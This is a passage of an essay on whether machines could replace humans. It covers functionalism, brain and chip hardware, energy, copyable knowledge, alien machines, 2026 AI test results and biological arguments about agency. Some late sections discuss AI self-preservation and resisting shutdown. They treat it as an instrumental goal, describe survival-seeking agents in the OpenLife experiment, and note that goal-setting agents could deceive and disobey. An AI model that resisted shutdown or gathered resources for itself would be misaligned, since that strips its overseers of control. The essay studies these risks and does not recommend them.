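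The brain, however, does not jump between definite states. Turing agreed that a tiny error in the estimated size of one nerve impulse could make a large difference to what happens next. But he argued that a computer could pass for a continuous machine without predicting exactly what that machine would do. If an interrogator asks a continuous calculating machine for the value of π, it might give a slightly inaccurate answer. A digital computer can't predict that answer, but it can choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and the interrogator will struggle to tell the two machines apart. In the same way, a computer could behave like a plausible brain without reproducing the behavior of any particular one. Turing's mathematical result doesn't cover speed, so a computer might still be too slow for this to be useful.

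In a 1951 BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said explicitly that the argument depends on the second premise. He argued that if the brain is a kind of machine, a suitably programmed computer can imitate it, but he conceded that quantum physics might make the brain's behaviour impossible to calculate. His Manchester lecture of the same year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, supports the fourth premise. He argued there that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would probably soon outstrip us.

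Some critics think mathematical logic blocks this conclusion. Turing proved that every machine of this kind must answer some questions wrongly or not at all, and the critics infer that human minds can do something no machine can. He replied that nobody has shown human minds to be free of such limits. A person who beats one machine on one question also hasn't beaten every machine. The objection matters even less to whether machines could succeed us, because humans came to dominate gorillas without being able to answer every question.

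Turing suspected that many people's real reason for objecting to machine intelligence was that they wanted man to be necessarily superior, since "then there is no danger of him losing his commanding position". He thought this called for consolation more than refutation. His suspicion doesn't count against anyone's arguments, because people can believe something true for a bad reason.

### Octopuses, robots and mousetraps

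Philosophers usually call the third premise multiple realisability. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) attacked the theory that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. Its defenders have to find a state that is present in every creature in pain, including mammals, octopuses and any possible aliens, and absent from every creature that cannot feel pain. They also have to do this for every other mental state. Finding even one mental state, such as hunger, that involves different chemistry in octopuses and mammals would refute the theory.

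Putnam admitted that evolution might have arrived at the same chemistry more than once, just as it produced physically very similar eyes in octopuses and mammals from different kinds of cells. He still thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one mental state would have different chemistry in different species.

Putnam's alternative was an early form of functionalism. It describes a system with a table of the system's possible states. For each combination of state and sensory input, the table gives the probability of each next state and each action. A very crude table might give an injured animal a 95 per cent chance of entering a state in which it guards the wound and avoids whatever hurt it. Putnam held that being in pain is having the right sort of table and receiving the right sort of input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reports that Ned Block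 and Jerry Fodor compared this with mousetraps, which are also defined by what they do.

Putnam's examples give the third premise only limited support, because they don't show that anyone could build a mind from silicon. The encyclopedia separates actual cases, in which different physical states produce the same mental state, from merely possible ones. The actual cases all involve living animals, while the robots and slime-filled Martians in the literature are imaginary.

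David Lewis replied to Putnam that the old theory survives if we apply it to one kind of creature at a time. Pain could be one state in humans and another in molluscs, just as there is one winning lottery number each week but it changes from week to week. This may rescue the theory, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to restrict minds to living things, since pain in robots could be a third state. Jaegwon Kim and John Bickle replied, more damagingly, that neuroscientists routinely assume that the mechanisms they find in one species carry over to others. If this assumption works because brains are fundamentally similar, there is less multiple realisation in nature than Putnam supposed.

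Putnam himself later turned against functionalism, arguing that two systems could share a mental state while running different computations. That is a problem for defining pain by a machine table, but it would make minds even less dependent on any one design.

There is more direct evidence for abilities than for feelings. Silicon chips already play chess, translate and prove theorems, so the third premise is true of some mental work, though it is still unclear how much.

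### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

The best-known argument that a silicon system could be conscious is in David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) Chalmers argues that any two systems with the same functional organisation, specified in enough detail, have the same experiences. His argument supports the third premise only if that premise is strengthened to cover consciousness.

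In one thought experiment, a chip replaces one of a person's neurons and responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. More chips then replace the other neurons one by one, until the whole brain is silicon. The person's behaviour never changes, because each chip does the same job as the neuron it replaced. If the fully silicon system has no experience at all, consciousness must have disappeared along the way, either suddenly or gradually.

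If consciousness disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron could switch off a whole field of experience, and putting the neuron back would switch it on again. Chalmers finds this hard to believe because the known fundamental laws contain no such jumps.

If consciousness faded as silicon replaced a person's neurons, someone halfway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would be mistaken about nearly everything he experiences. At a basketball game, Joe would exclaim about the bright red and yellow uniforms while experiencing only a tepid pink, and complain about the noise while hearing a distant rumble. Yet he would be rational and conscious, with nothing wrong in how his brain functions. Chalmers thinks this is logically possible but very unlikely in the actual world. In a second thought experiment, part of the brain has a silicon backup, and a switch alternates between the two.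 If the backup produced different experiences, flipping the switch repeatedly might change the person's experience of red to blue and back without the person noticing.

Chalmers doesn't claim to have proved his principle. His opponents can accept that Joe is possible and say that our confidence in our own reports is based on ordinary brains, and Joe no longer has one. The argument also assumes that a chip could perform all of a neuron's functions. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that Chalmers's principle could be true even if every conscious system has neurons, because the laws of nature might prevent any other material from having the required organisation. The principle would then not apply to any silicon system. Biological naturalists, who think consciousness depends on properties of living bodies, have their own reasons to doubt that chips could fully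 replace neurons.

Chalmers's thought experiment is much simpler when applied to intelligence. He stipulates that the finished silicon brain behaves as the original did. If engineers could actually carry out the replacement, they would have a non-biological system with human abilities, whether or not it felt anything.

### Neurons and chips

Much of the support for the fourth premise, that human intelligence is not the upper limit, comes from comparing the hardware of brains and computers. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces one such comparison from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom writes that neurons peak at about 200 spikes a second, while microprocessors run at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many.

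His figure for neurons is neither an average nor an absolute limit. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* infers a ceiling of about 250 to 1,000 spikes a second from the short recovery time a neuron needs after each spike. Its best guess for the average is 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. Electrode measurements tend to be higher because researchers miss the neurons that rarely fire, so the estimate relies partly on how much energy the brain has available for spikes.

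| | Human brain | Digital hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of basic events | average of 0.1–2 spikes per neuron per second; ceiling of about 250–1,000 | about 2 billion clock cycles per second |
| Speed of signals | up to about 120 metres per second | about 200 million metres per second in optical fibre |
| Size | about 1.25 litres | a data centre can include buildings several kilometres apart |
| Power | about 20 watts | 946 million watts of capacity at Colossus 2, a large AI data centre |

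Clock rate does not measure speed of thought, however, because each cycle is only a small step in a calculation, and the number of steps a task needs depends on how the system does it. The brain also does an enormous number of things at once. AI Impacts cites a count of 164 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, in the neocortex (the brain's outer layer). It estimates that neurons there fire 0.16 times a second on average, which would send about 26 trillion signals across those synapses every second. A processor that handled one signal per cycle, at two billion cycles a second, would need more than three and a half hours to process one second of those signals.

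Computers partly overcome this by working in parallel too, and chips built for AI do thousands of multiplications at once. But a language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece requires a pass through the whole network. It may answer an easy question before a person has finished reading it, but spend hours on a hard one.

Fast parts don't guarantee fast thought in brains either. ZME Science reports an estimate that people think at about 10 bits a second, although their eyes alone take in about a billion. One couldn't predict that rate of thought from the speed of nerve signals.

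Faster clock speeds give computers a real advantage on problems that nobody knows how to divide into parallel parts, where each step depends on the one before. Bostrom notes that anything the brain does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred steps in sequence. A computer can do billions in that time.

Signal speed matters most for size. The parts of a large system have to communicate, and slow signals make a large brain hard to coordinate. If a message has to go out and back within ten milliseconds, a nerve signal at 120 metres per second can serve a brain about 60 centimetres across. A signal in optical fibre could serve a system about 1,000 kilometres across, which is why Bostrom compares the limit for machines to a dwarf planet. Existing data centres are nowhere near that size. The research group Epoch AI generally counts buildings as one data centre if they are less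 than about 10 kilometres apart. Light in fibre covers 10 kilometres in 50 microseconds, while a fast nerve signal takes over a millisecond to cross a human brain. (Network switches add delays, but most nerve fibres are also slower than the fastest ones.)

Humans have only about three and a half times the brain volume of chimpanzees, but that increase, along with some changes in wiring, accompanied everything that separates our position from theirs. Size alone doesn't determine intelligence, since sperm whales have brains about five times the size of ours. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it becomes three and a half times as large in about thirteen months. There's no reason to expect the same leap in ability each time, but data centres aren't subject to the limits on a human brain,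 which has to fit through a birth canal and run on food.

### The energy bill

The brain's great advantage is efficiency. *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026) puts its power consumption at 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the Colossus 2 data centre had a capacity of about 946 megawatts in November 2026, equal to the power use of about 47 million brains. The largest data centre, New Carlisle, had 1,037 megawatts, equal to nearly 52 million brains. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

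If machines need so much more power than a few people do for the same work, superhuman machines might need more than we could ever supply. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* makes this argument and concludes that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future and can't be built with present semiconductor technology, although it accepts that superintelligence is possible in principle.

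The weak point in the argument from energy supply is its estimate of how much computation a superintelligence would need. Kaj Sotala, who has written about the advantages of digital minds, notes that nobody knows this even for a mind like ours. He cites a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom that put the most likely figure for running a copy of a human brain between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations a second. The supercomputer Frontier performs about 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> a second on 21 megawatts. At that efficiency, the low estimate would take about 12 megawatts, a small fraction of Colossus 2's power. The high estimate would take about 125 million megawatts, roughly six times the power that all of humanity uses. The argument therefore depends on which estimate is right, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* itself warns that measuring brains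 in operations per second may be a mistake.

A machine also doesn't need to be efficient to be superior. Aeroplanes use far more energy than geese, but they can carry three hundred people across the Atlantic. A power company can supply a data centre with another hundred megawatts, whereas a person can't become cleverer by consuming a thousand times more energy. Comparing a data centre's power use with a brain's is also slightly unfair to machines, because a brain needs a body. The whole body uses about 100 watts, so Colossus 2 uses as much power as about nine and a half million people, before counting the energy needed to grow their food and heat their homes. One data centre also serves many users at once.

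Chips also have more room to improve than brains do. Erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, known as the Landauer limit. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* uses a model of the brain to put its minimum at about 2.37 watts, compared with an estimated 3 watts that the brain actually uses for computing and communication. Modern computers use about a billion times their own minimum. The figure for the brain is doubtful, because 2.37 watts at body temperature is enough to erase about 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits a second, or some thirty million bits for each synaptic signal in the calculation above. If the brain erases far fewer bits than that, it is also much further from its limit. The gap for chips doesn't depend on that model, though nobody knows how much of it engineers can close.

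### Knowledge that can be copied

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks the most important advantage of digital systems is how they share what they learn. A neural network stores its knowledge in weights, numbers adjusted during training that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. Because digital hardware does exactly the same calculation every time, copying the weights to another machine gives it the same abilities.

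The copies can also learn together. If a thousand copies read different books, each computes how its weights should change, and every copy then applies the average of those changes, so all of them benefit from all the books. Developers do something like this when they train large models, although a model in everyday use usually doesn't learn permanently from its conversations.

People can't copy knowledge directly from one brain to another. A person's knowledge depends on the strengths of connections between particular neurons, and those strengths would be useless in someone else's brain. We teach by talking and writing, so the learner has to reconstruct the knowledge from limited information, and whatever we don't pass on is lost when we die. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about a hundred bits, while two copies of a large network can share trillions of bits at once.

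In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Hinton calls the brain's method mortal computation. Digital hardware uses a great deal of energy to make every copy behave identically, which allows knowledge to be copied from one machine to another. Hardware that learned to exploit its own irregularities could use far less energy, but its knowledge would work only in that one device. The ability to copy knowledge therefore doesn't come from silicon, since a silicon device built this way would be mortal too.

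Bostrom lists duplicability and memory sharing among the advantages of machine intelligence. He imagines a billion copies of a program pooling their memories every hour, whereas a human child starts out helpless and knows nothing of what its parents learnt. Machines can also hold more in working memory than the four or five items that people can, and microprocessors don't tire after a few hours or decay after a few decades. Programmers can experiment on software in ways that would be difficult or dangerous with a living brain. They might give it specialised abilities for engineering or programming, like those evolution gave us for seeing. We recognise a face without effort but have to work at geometry, although recognising a face takes more computation.

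The remaining advantage, goal coordination, is less certain than the others. A group of identical programs with a common goal would avoid the rivalries that waste so much human effort. But if each program's goal is to keep itself running, identical programs have a reason to compete for the same computer. They also share the same blind spots, so a billion copies could all make the same mistake. And Bostrom concedes that sharing memories requires a common format, which two different AI systems might not have.

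Our brains are no larger than they were fifty thousand years ago. We have become more powerful since then by pooling knowledge through speech, writing and institutions, which pass it on slowly and with errors. If that helped us so much, fast and exact copying could plausibly help machines a lot. Machines also start with most of what we have written down.

### Intelligence elsewhere in the universe

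Several astronomers and philosophers argue that if we ever find intelligent aliens, they will probably be machines. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue that chemistry and metabolism limit organic brains, and that ours may already be close to the limit. They think machines might overtake us within a century or two and then last for billions of years. If life elsewhere follows a similar course, civilisations are both technological and biological for only a very brief period, and we would be unlikely to find one during it.

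Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, had reached a similar conclusion in *Cultural Evolution, the Postbiological Universe and SETI* (2003). His "intelligence principle" is that a culture will improve its intelligence whenever it can, because a society that doesn't may not last. Many civilisations would be much older than ours and would have had plenty of time to do this. The philosopher Susan Schneider adds, in *Alien Minds* (2015), that our species went from radio to the early stages of AI in little more than a century, and that silicon seems to be a better medium for processing information than neurons.

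The argument that machine civilisations outnumber biological ones depends most on how long the machines last. Suppose the biological phase of a technological civilisation lasts ten thousand years and the machine phase a billion. If every civilisation makes the change, then at a random moment machine civilisations outnumber biological ones by 100,000 to 1. If only one civilisation in a thousand makes it, machine civilisations still outnumber biological ones by 100 to 1. The argument therefore holds even if most societies might destroy themselves first, or might smash their machines as the people of *Erewhon* did. But if the machine phase also lasts only ten thousand years, machine civilisations can't outnumber biological ones, even when every civilisation makes the change.

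No machine has run for a thousand years without repairs, so we have no evidence about how long intelligent machines could last. The astronomer Avi Loeb, in Scientific American's *Microbes, Natural Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI systems drifting between stars to outlast them. But he also observes that microbes or crocodiles may outlast an intelligent species, so endurance is evidently not a sign of intelligence. Loeb also disagrees with Rees and Livio about evolution. He calls such AI systems the ultimate winners of survival of the fittest, whereas they expect natural selection to stop applying and the machines to lead "quiet, contemplative lives".

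The argument also provides no independent evidence about our own future. It takes the expectation that machines will overtake humans and applies it to other planets, so anyone who doubts that expectation will doubt the argument too. Finding an alien machine would provide such evidence, but the silence so far is as consistent with an empty galaxy as with quiet machines.

Rees and Livio point out that electronic systems need neither air nor liquid water and may even work better in zero gravity. Biology is therefore a handicap almost everywhere, though much less of one on the surface of a planet like Earth, where air and water are readily available.

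### Machine performance by late 2026

The case so far has been about what is possible in principle. The 2026 test results are relevant to the practical objection that nobody can build a machine good enough.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments in which the player receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Humans can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. The April revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the best score by a leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as 0.50 per cent. On 24 July, the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16 per cent.

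On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it keeps in view. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also by the foundation, explains that the lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which allows a like-for-like comparison with other models. The higher score came from a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. The lower figure is the right one for measuring progress. But the higher figure also matters if we want to know what a machine can do, rather than what a model can do unaided, since people also use memory aids such as notebooks.

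FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The first score used the original 50 problems, and the second used 43 from a corrected version of June 2026, after Epoch AI had addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections account for some of the rise, but they can't plausibly account for most of it.

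Newer results go beyond problems with known answers. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to decide which results are important.

The research organisation METR tests models on tasks closer to ordinary work. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier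 AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks. The January figures implied that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but later estimates by others put the doubling time closer to four months.

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for anything that matters. If a project consists of five tasks in a row, and failing any one of them ruins it, a system that succeeds at each task half the time will finish about 3 per cent of projects. Checking and retrying can raise that rate a great deal, but only if the system can detect its failures.

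Research without a known answer has been harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering on their own, but the researchers who wrote the two papers judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis's team got a similar outcome when they repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol. Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. The failure is still informative because the agents had the technical skill but lacked something closer to judgement about which experiments would settle the question and what the findings meant.

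These results make it hard to maintain that only living brains can do difficult intellectual work. People made similar claims about chess and Go. The fourth premise is already true of many skills, including some that take humans years of training, but it isn't yet clearly true of the whole range that Bostrom's definition requires.

### From test scores to action

A test needs a question, an endpoint and a way to mark the answer. Most of the activities that give humans dominance lack at least one of these. Governments don't get a list of the problems they will face that year, and it may take decades to find out whether a decision was right. Tests also rarely include opponents who adapt, or mistakes that destroy something expensive.

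Scores can mislead even about the skill they are supposed to measure. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, leading models had been trained on some of the problems. At least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems in the audit also had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so it isn't obvious whether scores are too high or too low overall.

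MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports Demirer, Musolff and Yang's finding that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Writing code is one step in making something people want, and speeding it up leaves the other steps as slow as before. Similarly, a machine that thought a thousand times faster than a chemist would still have to wait for the reaction to finish.

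*Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* cites Moravec's observation that many of the tasks hardest for people are easy for machines, and many of the easiest, such as driving to work, are hard for them. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so the driving example is less convincing than it was. But a system could score perfectly on every test described here and still depend on people to keep its electricity on, because none requires a machine to climb a pylon in bad weather or find out why a pump has stopped.

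## The case that only a living thing could take our place

There are three arguments that machines could never take our place. One starts from the fact that people can feel, another from the fact that they have their own reasons for acting, and the third from the fact that they think with brains nobody fully understands. Different people defend these arguments, and they disagree about how much machines will be able to do. Many who think consciousness depends on life, for example, are willing to call machines intelligent.

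### Machines without experience

Searle, who gave biological naturalism its name, argued that a program could reproduce the pattern of events in a brain without producing any experience, just as a computer can simulate a rainstorm in great detail without getting anyone wet. He thought the brain is itself a kind of machine, and that another machine with the same causal powers would be conscious too, even if it weren't made of flesh. But he held that running a program isn't enough to give a machine those powers.

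The usual objection to Searle's Chinese Room is that even if the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system of man, rulebook and paper might. Searle replied, as Loginov and colleagues recount, that adding paper to a man who doesn't understand Chinese can hardly produce understanding. He also argued that the man could memorise the rulebook and work in his head. The man would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

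Loginov and colleagues answer by imagining a native speaker of Chinese whose brain cells can no longer pass signals to each other, so a tiny demon carries the signals between them. The speaker still understands Chinese, whether or not the demon does. So it can be a mistake to look for understanding in the part that does the work. They also suggest that Searle could reply that the speaker can still see, act and remember, while the man in the room deals only in symbols. This reply is much weaker against a program that controls a robot than against one that only exchanges text.

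Searle's comparison with a simulated storm, which wets nobody, doesn't hold for every simulation. A simulated calculator really does add, as a commenter points out in *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, an online discussion. Whether a simulated mind would be conscious depends on whether consciousness is more like rain or more like arithmetic, and the comparison doesn't settle which. Intelligence is much more clearly like arithmetic, since a simulated chess player makes real moves and real soldiers can carry out a simulated general's orders.

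The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives reasons to think that simulating consciousness would not produce it, just as simulating rain does not make anything wet. His paper *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* defines intelligence by what a system can do, and consciousness by whether it feels like anything to be that system. His version of biological naturalism holds that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

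Seth mainly disputes the idea that the right computation is enough for consciousness. A computation in Turing's sense is a series of steps in which only the order matters, so each step could take a nanosecond or a week. Brains may depend on things this definition leaves out, such as exact timing, continuous electric fields and chemicals that drift between cells. Some of the body's functions, like digestion and metabolism, also require particular materials. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, an introduction to Seth's views, adds that some neurons interact with metabolism, so simulating a whole brain would require simulating metabolism as well.

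Loginov and colleagues use a thought experiment to show why timing might matter. The people of a very crowded planet simulate, neuron by neuron, a few seconds in the brain of the philosopher David Hume as he drinks claret. Nobody performs more than one action a day, so the simulation takes several years. The computation is the same as it would be if they worked faster, yet it is hard to believe that the taste of wine arises anywhere on the planet. A functionalist can accept that it does, and our intuitions about such a planet are poor evidence because they come from dealing with people and animals.

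Seth thinks conscious machines are unlikely if AI continues along its present path, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. He doesn't claim to have shown that they are impossible, and he allows that life need not be based on carbon, which leaves room for a living machine.

The best reply to Seth is to ask which feature of life consciousness depends on. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth explores may not be unique to living systems. If consciousness depends on exact timing, for example, some electronic circuits have that too. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* adds that there is no empirical evidence of any biological process that consciousness uniquely requires. This point is weaker than it sounds, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so it's hard to say what such evidence would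 look like. The same article notes that people with sensory implants and motor prostheses show no sign of disrupted experience, but these devices replace very little of the brain.

Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, has raised a similar doubt in a paper that asks whether only "meat machines" can be conscious. He discussed the question with the physicist Sean Carroll on the podcast Mindscape in January 2026. Functionalists hold that only the role a mental state plays is essential to it. Block asks whether consciousness might also depend on the mechanism that fills the role, particularly the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations. In humans the role and the mechanism always occur together, so we can't tell from our own experience which of them matters. Block's question is a good reason to doubt that computation is enough for consciousness, but it leaves open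 which processes might matter and whether engineers could reproduce them in nonbiological materials.

AI researchers are less doubtful on the whole, though building AI doesn't make them experts on consciousness. In a 2024 survey of 582 of them, cited in *AI and Consciousness*, 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent expected it by 2100.

Even if Searle and Seth are right that no computer of the present kind will ever feel anything, that would prevent displacement only if taking over required some ability that unconscious systems can't have. Seth says that consciousness might be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence, but his example, regret, is a conscious experience that requires a certain kind of intelligence. To regret a choice, a creature has to compare it with the alternatives. He also finds it plausible that the laws of nature allow either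 consciousness or intelligence without the other.

Damasio is just as sure that minds depend on living bodies, but in *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious* he credits bacteria and plants, which have no minds, with a non-explicit intelligence that keeps them alive. So even if the consciousness argument is sound, it is mostly about what a machine successor would lack.

### Goals of one's own

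The second argument starts from autopoiesis, which is easiest to see in a single cell. The cell's metabolism turns nutrients into proteins, fats and other large molecules. A new protein is a long chain that must fold into a particular shape to work, and it folds properly only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. The cell maintains that composition by moving nutrients in and waste out through its membrane. The membrane is made of fats, and the channels through it are folded proteins, both of which come from metabolism. Metabolism, the fluid and the membrane depend on one another, and if one fails for long, so do the others.

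A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax it burns, but it doesn't make its wick. A cell makes nearly all of the machinery it needs to survive, and falls apart if it stops making it. This gives the cell something like a stake in what happens. When a bacterium swims towards sugar, the sugar is good for the bacterium itself, whether or not anyone takes an interest in bacteria.

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), Johannes Jaeger, who works on the philosophy of biology in Vienna, argues that algorithms do not act for themselves as living things do. He accepts that a program can choose between tasks and run for a long time without supervision. But people supply the objective, the data and the computer, so in his view the program always acts on someone else's behalf. It also does nothing to stay in existence. A user can save a copy, erase the program and reload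 it years later, and it will work as well as before.

Jaeger thinks this difference is fundamental to how cells and computers work. Engineers keep software and hardware apart so that one computer can run many programs. In a cell, DNA encodes the enzymes that read it, as if a program had to build the processor that runs it. The code doesn't specify everything, since proteins get their shapes from physics and the state of the whole cell. Giving a program a robot body doesn't remove the difference, because someone else has to design the sensors and motors and connect them to the program.

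Jaeger concludes that algorithms operate in a "small world", where every problem has a definite form, while organisms live in a "large world", where most problems don't. Someone repairing a pump has to decide whether last night's frost matters, or the new noise, or the colour of the casing. She could use a rule to decide what is relevant, but she would first need to know which facts the rule should consider, which is the same problem. Jaeger calls this the problem of relevance, and doesn't think any algorithm can solve it. His definition of general intelligence has seven parts. Algorithms can handle reasoning, problem solving and some learning, but he thinks they can't manage the other four, which are common sense, setting their own goals, dealing with ambiguity and finding new ways to represent what they know.

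If Jaeger is right, artificial general intelligence is extremely unlikely in the current framework. He expects that if anyone ever creates it, it will come out of a biological laboratory. That might take a long time, because nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch, as *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) points out.

Jaeger's case is weakest where it infers what a system can do from what matters to it. He says that even a bacterium deals with the problem of relevance, because evolution has given it mechanisms that tell food from poison. But it has those mechanisms because natural selection tried many variants and kept those that responded to the right things, not because the bacterium worked out what is relevant. Training also tries many settings of a network and keeps those that do well, so it might give a machine a working sense of relevance too. Jaeger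 can reply that nothing is relevant *to* the machine, because it has nothing to lose. This may be true, but a machine that reliably detects the frost will still find the fault, even with nothing to lose.

AI performance since 2023 is mixed evidence for Jaeger's argument. He already granted that algorithms beat people at many well-defined tasks, so results in mathematics don't count against it. Games whose rules and goals the player has to discover are harder to reconcile with it, although he could say that their designers still fixed the goal in advance. AI agents' failure to choose the right experiments in open-ended research is roughly what he would expect.

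Other biologists and engineers accept that agency is important but deny that machines must lack it. López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish four things that people often treat as one: maintaining oneself, pursuing goals, acting in anticipation of the future, and opening up new possibilities. They agree that a tool gets its purpose from its user and an organism from its own organisation, but they don't think this difference alone separates every organism from every possible machine.

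In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) treat the abilities of living things as ideas for engineers. In one of their examples, researchers moved a tadpole's eyes to its tail. The eyes connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain, but the tadpole could still learn from what it saw. Pezzulo and Levin suggest that engineers could get similar flexibility by building machines from active parts that keep reconstructing what the whole can do. If this worked, it might produce a successor that was alive in Jaeger's sense but not biological in the narrow sense.

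### Six agents with a budget

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to artificial agents that look after themselves. They gave six AI agents long-term memories, online accounts and means of payment, and put them on the internet for about twelve weeks without assigned tasks. Each agent ran on a language model that cost money every time it was used, and an agent that used up its budget would count as dead.

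One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and together the agents devised a signature scheme to confirm that an agent was running by itself and not passing on a human's instructions. They also became somewhat more cautious after one ran a command with an access key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it. But they were bad at earning money. Early on, a timer woke them every five minutes, and most of the daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep. Starting from a balance of $600, no agent earned enough to keep going, so on 9 May the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June an agent called sami sold one copy of a book of its own essays for $5, enough to pay for eight hours at the rate of the allowance.

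It isn't clear how much of the agents' independence was their own. The underlying software came with instructions not to pursue self-preservation and to stay quiet unless addressed. After the researchers removed these instructions and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world", unprompted activity rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new description from anything that emerged by itself. An agent that tries to survive because its instructions describe it as alive is a good example of what Jaeger means by mimicry.

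Masumori and colleagues found that a language model that is good at solving the problems people give it is much worse at finding problems whose solution would help it persist. This is the result most favourable to Jaeger, and they don't claim to have achieved autopoiesis. They attribute part of the failure to phone checks and CAPTCHAs that keep agents from opening accounts online. Stronger models have appeared since, but even a profitable agent would be buying computing from people, whereas a cell makes its own machinery.

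### Would a lack of agency protect us?

If Jaeger is right, no algorithm will ever want to rule the world for its own sake. That would rule out the AI villains of fiction, but people can still lose control to things that want nothing. Viruses, for example, destroy living things, though Damasio doesn't count them as alive because they have no metabolism and can't reproduce without a host.

Goals that people supply can be dangerous too. If a company tells a capable system to maximise profits, being switched off or running short of money or computing power would get in the way. The system could therefore resist shutdown and gather resources without any instinct for survival. Philosophers call such aims instrumental goals, because they help with almost any other goal. Jaeger would object to saying that the system has aims at all, but the system would be just as hard to switch off whatever we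 called them.

He also argues that a program can affect the world only through the people who use it or the hardware people have connected to it. That is true, but people already connect programs to banks, weapons and power grids. This dependence on people would protect us only if we could always disconnect the programs in time.

If algorithms can't be agents, perhaps they can't be dominant either, because dominance means having the decisive say. Humans might then lose control to a mass of automated systems without anything taking our place. A defender of biology could claim to have been right that machines can't succeed us, but we would be no better off than if they had.

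The lack of agency may not last, either. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, agrees with Jaeger that general intelligence requires drives of one's own, including self-preservation, and that present language models lack them. Unlike Jaeger, he thinks artificial agents could have such drives. He also thinks useful ones would need them, because a robot waiter or nursing attendant constantly meets unforeseen situations and has to form its own goals and change its plans. If so, developers have a reason to add the drives that Jaeger regards as missing. But an agent that can set its own goals and plans can also deceive and disobey, so if Minai is right, no machine can be both fully capable and completely safe.

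### Minds too complex to model

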